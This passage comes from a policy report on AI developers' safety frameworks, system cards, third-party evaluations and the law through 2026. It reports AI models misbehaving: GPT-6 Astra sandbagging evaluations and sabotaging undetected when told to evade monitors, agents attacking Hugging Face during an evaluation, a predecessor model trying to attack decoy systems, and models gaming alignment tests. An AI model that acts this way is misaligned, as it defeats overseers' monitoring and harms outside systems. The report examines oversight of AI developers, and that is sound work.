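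Companies can also set very different thresholds for the same danger. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of model improvements arriving five times as fast as in 2024. A company whose research had sped up fourfold would be far past Anthropic's threshold but might not have reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, but at that level its policy requires only better security.

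### How the promises changed

In its first framework, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, planned regular safety drills, and said it would not release any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version dropped this limit, and that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. AI safety experts were split over the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

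Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The loss of the "medium" limit is harder to assess. The old grade measured the risk that remained after safeguards. The new one measures the model's ability, and safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards might have passed under either rule. OpenAI says the lower grades had played no part in how it operated. But replacing a defined grade with the word "sufficiently" makes the decision depend more on who is judging.

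OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because it thought the problem needed solutions across society and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It made the framework stricter in other ways, by making self-improvement a separate category and requiring safeguards against misbehaviour inside the company for some models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it included so little about how certain OpenAI had to be.

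In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. In February 2026 it gave up the general promise to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

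A company considering one model can reasonably argue that withholding it prevents little harm if criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model. But every company can point to another's release to argue that its own adds hardly any risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows the resulting decline in standards but doesn't set a minimum, because the rival can lower its standards again.

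The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause even if competitors do not. Its reviewers call this "moving goalposts", a fair criticism of the changes to these pledges. Safety frameworks need to change as companies learn from testing their models, but the pledges mattered most for the time when models became dangerous and competitors were close behind, and the companies weakened or voided them as that time approached.

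xAI is the clearest case of a developer moving its thresholds. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

The xAI case appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score up to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

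Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall without new science.

The weakest area was risk analysis, where even that imaginary best company would have scored only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. None scored above 10% on identifying kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. The criteria asked for safeguards against loss of control, but most companies described research they hoped to do. Only Anthropic documented in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

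Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies against a benchmark they call aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it controls a third of its risk. They didn't check whether anyone followed the policies or whether the thresholds were sensible, so a company could score well for a clearly written threshold that was far too high. The ranking also depends on which evidence is used. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but two broader assessments put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 revision, so it can't show how the revision affected the score.

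The *AI Safety Index* covers practices as well as frameworks. In its Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, all volunteers, graded nine companies on 37 indicators and briefly explained their grades. They used public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
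|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D− | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | C− | C− | F | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D− | D− | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F | D− | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D | D− | D− |
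| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | D− | D− | F | F | F |

Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, was the weakest area. Of the eight companies that also had grades from winter 2025, four did worse overall and only Meta did better.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Sceptical reviewers would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, because those grades depend heavily on how dangerous the reviewer expects future models to be. The grades for information sharing depend less on that.

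Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers may have missed good practices at those companies. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own controls. This is a fair point about ordinary business use, but those controls don't stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

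The first real test of OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, came in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter security rules. Many of these jobs were still on hold on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also said it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).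 On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring that can stop a task, even though this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Strong evidence supported the rating, as did the AI Security Institute's later tests on a simulated network.

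It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. OpenAI stopped some work, continued other work under tighter controls, and released Astra before finishing the revision. *Path to Astra* specifies that the safeguards must prevent attackers from using the model for serious attacks and contain the model quickly if it acts without authorisation. It reports many test results, but no score that Astra had to reach.

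OpenAI could answer that Astra didn't officially become Critical until September 1, when the safeguards were in place. That may be consistent with the text, but then what a company must do depends heavily on when it makes the rating official. For three and a half weeks, Astra was a model that might be Critical, which called for extra safeguards but let OpenAI choose what to stop.

Some of the safety evidence was also weaker than it first appeared. OpenAI built decoy targets to test whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and cautioned that a lack of failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

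In *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. This is a significant weakness because OpenAI relied on monitoring as a second layer of defence. However, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules in the first place.

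### METR and Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy now relies on periodic risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. In the first, which covered the period to February 2026, the company concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been right.

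The next report came out on August 14 and covered models up to July 15. This time METR had much more access, including a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

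The two findings are compatible, because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. A model that crosses the threshold can still be fairly safe, but the company is supposed to start preparing at that point. If the company believes that its models haven't crossed the threshold, it has no reason to start preparing.

Such a disagreement is hard to settle. Judging whether AI has doubled the rate of progress requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic's researchers would have worked without it, which nobody can observe. The confidential evidence that METR saw was also ambiguous. METR can publish its disagreement, but it has no power to declare the threshold crossed.

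The review also came 113 days after the date it assessed. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete could double at the rate METR measured in November. Outside reviewers might work faster with earlier access, but this one could only judge models that Anthropic had already had for months.

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

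### Models in use before release

Frameworks that focus on public release miss earlier risks, because a company's staff may use a model for weeks or months beforehand. Customers can't get the model's help with a weapon during that time, but an employee could misuse it, a thief could steal its parameters, and the model itself could do damage through its access to the company's computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a release check would have come too late to stop the attack.

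OpenAI's 2025 framework covers part of this gap. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High for biology doesn't need safeguards against misuse until external release, though it needs security against theft during development. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its main training runs, and didn't monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools.

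Safeguards can also fail to cover contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but didn't apply them to contractors' chats until April 2026. Contractors are easier to vet than the public, and the report doesn't mean that anyone obtained help with a weapon. Still, for eleven months, a large part of the models' use lacked a safeguard that had justified their release.

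Companies have begun to assess internal use directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. With Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release.

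### How often results have changed a release

There are several documented cases since 2025 in which a company changed its plans for a model because of what it found.

| Model | What the company found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Possible help with biological weapons; deception in an early version | Stricter safeguards and further training before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Strong hacking ability | Access for selected organisations only |
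| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Critical cyber ability | Parts of development and release delayed; advanced cyber use restricted |
| Anthropic's new frontier models (November 2026) | Misuse filters that needed improvement | General release paused |

The criterion of consequence is partly met. Results have delayed releases, restricted access and led to more safeguards, whereas risk assessment had much less effect on the release of BERT or Switch-C. But frameworks weren't the only reason for such measures. Anthropic said that its policy hadn't required it to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack as well as the evidence about Astra.

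No company has publicly confirmed that it permanently abandoned a finished language model because the model crossed a threshold. The nearest candidate is Anthropic's Model 2, which the company disclosed in August and has no plans to release, according to The Next Web. Its risks might be the reason, but companies also drop models that are too expensive to run or that a better model has surpassed.

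Outsiders also can't count the models that companies quietly cancelled or the dangerous results that were explained away. A delay that a company attributes to safety may have had a commercial cause, and the reverse is possible too. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, employees can ask for a summary of what the group recommended, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it, so the public can't tell whether the leaders have ever released a model against the group's advice.

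## What developers disclose, and what outsiders can check

The public learns about most release decisions from a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The developer chooses what goes into the card and usually hopes to sell the model. A card can still be good evidence, but readers can easily overlook what it omits.

### How to read a system card

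When a system card concludes that a model's score on a set of hacking tasks is below the company's threshold, the score may come from a version that the public never gets. Developers often keep training a model after testers have seen it, which can remove a fault or make the model more capable. Apollo Research's warning about deception in Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version that Anthropic then trained further, so readers needed separate evidence about the released version.

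A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers tried. A model card should state which safeguards they switched off, what tools they gave the model and how many attempts it had, because a score of 31% after one attempt with basic tools doesn't show how well the model could do with more attempts or better tools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tended to publish plenty of test results but often explained their methods too briefly for others to repeat the tests.

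No company in the study adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model may look more knowledgeable than it is if its training data included the answers to a biology exam, or safer than it is if the data included the questions used to test whether it refuses harmful requests.

Tests that nobody ran are harder to spot, but a reader can look for them by comparing a model's card with the company's safety framework, the card for its previous model and a competitor's card. A company may have a good reason for dropping a test, for instance that every new model passed it, but it should give that reason.

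A card should also identify who made the decision and on what grounds, especially if the tests were inconclusive. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and noted that in its own earlier research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Outsiders could at least discuss the survey, because Anthropic had summarised the results. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

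### Late and missing cards

Google began offering Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card, only six pages long, about three weeks later. People were already using the model in the meantime, but Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when it made the model generally available. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), British lawmakers scrutinized the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

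In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That argument is reasonable in principle, since a model weaker than those already on the market adds little risk. But OpenAI decided for itself which models count as frontier, and outsiders would have needed the missing test results to check that claim. Meta released its flagship model, Llama 4, the same month and never published a technical report for it, according to Stanford HAI.

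xAI took about six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That was much quicker than DeepSeek's eight months with R1, and less serious, because a company can still restrict a closed model if a late report reveals a problem.

A developer may test a model on time and still publish its model card late. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and that may well be true. But a hospital or bank deciding in early April whether to use the model had only Google's assurance. A card published on time can also be incomplete. OpenAI waited until six days after GPT-6 Astra's release to explain how one of its most impressive safety tests related to the model's training.

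### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best attempt to measure whether the whole industry has become more secretive, which individual cases can't establish. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose pretrained model.) Researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, each concerning one piece of information, such as the energy used in training or the main sources of the training data. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, and the others cover the model itself and how people use it.

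| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and required more useful information for several of the old ones. The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

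The list of companies also changed. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so roughly half of the fall came from adding them.

Individual companies' scores are better evidence of a decline. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18 and OpenAI's by 14 points. The new indicators probably explain some of these drops, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon were scored on the same indicators and lost only six, five and two points. Mistral's score may also have fallen because it chose not to submit a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

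Some companies stopped publishing particular facts, which a change in scoring can't explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its flagship model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It was still one of the three most open companies in the index.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on such information, and its models are not among the most capable, so it has fewer secrets rivals would want. Its score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though a frontier developer might not be able to match it safely. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model parameters but still scored low, so publishing parameters doesn't guarantee openness about anything else.

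Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle of the range on their transparency index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless got their best grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index for information sharing. The two indexes measure different things, and a company can publish long reports on dangerous capabilities while keeping its training data secret. Ten of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed nothing about their models' environmental impact, the first concern that Bender and colleagues raised in 2021. Training data was among the least transparent subjects, so the "documentation debt" they warned of mostly remains.

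### Models used inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card too late to inform anyone about the model's use inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers could report about models they use internally. The paper includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too.

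| Subject | Examples of what a developer could disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones; its scores on tests relevant to automating AI research; its share of the computation the company spends on running models internally |
| Use | Which tasks it does; whether it works without human direction for seconds, hours or days; what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews |
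| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether testers have tried to make it fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; what staff will do if the model behaves worryingly |

The figures for unsupervised working time and expert review seem especially useful. If an agent can change the training software for a whole day and nobody reviews its work, an error or deliberate sabotage could affect the next model before anyone notices. Outsiders could also compare these figures fairly easily from year to year.

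Developers have some good reasons to withhold such information. A competitor could learn about a new pretraining run long before the resulting model came out, or copy a new way of using AI in research. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. A detailed description of the monitoring system could help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid detection.

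Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest reporting test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They accept that a company can't fully protect its reputation if outsiders discover a bad practice, but argue that the company is better off finding out before the practice causes an accident. That may be true for the company in the long run, but it's less clear that a manager about to launch a product would be better off.

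Anthropic already discloses some information of this kind. It published test results for Mythos before the model's release and reported that its staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview. That estimate doesn't mean that research advances four times as fast, because some of the extra work may be of little value and large training runs still take weeks.

### How much access outsiders get

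Anyone can test a public product, but only after its release and with its safeguards switched on. The company can also change the product between tests. Some evaluators get a model earlier. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Such testing reveals little about how the company monitors the model or who decided to release it.

Evaluators can learn more by reading confidential documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted copy and other internal materials, so it could check whether the public version fairly represented the private one. But it couldn't be sure that the private version was complete, and after an earlier review METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to mislead it.

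For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR was able to test the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning the models write before answering. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted, so deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction.

Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group, also found gaps in OpenAI's system during a three-week exercise. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving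 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The most extensive arrangement so far puts evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

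A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of the arrangement. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. This overstates METR's independence, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

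Financial independence is less of a problem, though it is imperfect. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a good test of what deep access can achieve. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

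METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises this as the company developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks and does not establish how far the gains extend to messier work.

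The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

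In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that outsiders who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times what it was. If the rate has tripled, the figure is 2.6. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling, so METR's range of uncertainty includes values on both sides of it. The calculation also understates AI's effect somewhat, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during METR's baseline period. Mowshowitz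 quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which matters a great deal because the answer is so close to the threshold.

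Anthropic's reason for withholding the information, that it could help other developers move faster, has some merit. If METR had published a method for doubling the speed of AI research, it would have worsened the race it worries about. But withholding the information also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz suspects that METR's full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish, and wants Congress to demand the complete report. The unpublished evidence may not be decisive, though, because much of it was ambiguous.

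*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where secrecy is harder to defend. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but left out how close it was to two. It's hard to see how disclosing this would have helped a competitor.

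Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. METR disclosed the change, and also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions, a problem that is harder to fix.

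### Whether to verify or publish

More formal audits might make outside evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Investors similarly rely on a company's audited accounts without seeing every invoice. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

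In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the current talk about auditing and verification is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it, and Cotra argues that people studying loss of control, unlike accountants, have neither. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may even do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them, so an auditor who certified such a result would be giving a personal opinion.

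Cotra therefore wants outside groups to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share information privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have little to gain from faster AI development. And it helps readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

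Companies reply that some of this evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish. Anthropic says that information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will require some redactions. In its own investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

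The strength of each argument depends on what the evaluator is checking. An auditor can confirm confidentially that a company has fixed a security flaw, or that its filters cover contractors as well as customers, because competent people would mostly agree on the answer. Publishing the details might only help an attacker. But whether AI has doubled the speed of research is a matter of interpretation, and METR's judgement is just one expert opinion. For questions like that, Cotra has the better argument, and companies should have to justify each redaction separately.

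### What companies do with the findings

Even a well-supported finding does little to protect people if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues examined how often companies respond publicly to such findings. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside groups. They judged that 211 of these identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company, and that 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

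For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the fault would count as not responding. Some companies surely did this, since announcing a fix can draw attention to the weakness, so the 86% isn't an estimate of the share of findings that companies ignored.

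It is still a poor result. Most of these reports were already public, so developers rarely had to keep quiet about a fix to keep the problem secret. Without a public response, customers can't tell whether a fault they have read about still exists, and other evaluators don't know whether to test for it again.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in food safety, medicine and transport. They found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings about possible hazards, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

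## What the law requires before release

For most of the time since 2018, no law in Europe or the United States required developers to assess a language model before releasing it, so governments relied on promises. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4, seven American companies promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test their systems before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set, but neither these promises nor those made in 2023 carried a penalty.

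In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public chatbots that could sway opinion, though its rules focus on what the chatbots say rather than on abilities such as hacking.

The table shows when the lasting duties in Europe and the American states began or will begin, and how long after OpenAI published GPT-3 and GPT-4.

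| Date | Step | Months after GPT-3 | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 62 | 29 |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | 67 | 34 |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU can investigate and fine developers | 74 | 41 |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect | 79 | 46 |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois requires safety frameworks and yearly audits | 91 | 58 |

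The five-year delay after GPT-3 probably did little harm, because that model could do hardly any of the damage these laws address. The delay after GPT-4 matters more, because the best model's time horizon grew from under four minutes to about two hours before the first European duties took effect.

### The four laws side by side

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
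| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What they must assess | Systemic risks, including through adversarial tests of the model | Catastrophic risks, by the methods in the company's own framework | As in California | As in California, with an independent audit each year from 2028 |
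| What they must publish or report | Notice to the Commission that such a model exists or is coming; serious incidents | A framework; a report on each new model by its release date; critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | As in New York |

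None of the four makes a developer wait for official permission to release a model.

### Europe's duties and their first use

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. Most developers of these models have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the Act. The Code covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before they release a model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show that it complies in some other way.

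For the first year, the AI Office could ask questions but not punish anyone. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can also fine the developer or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice.

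The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this a new kind of public warning.

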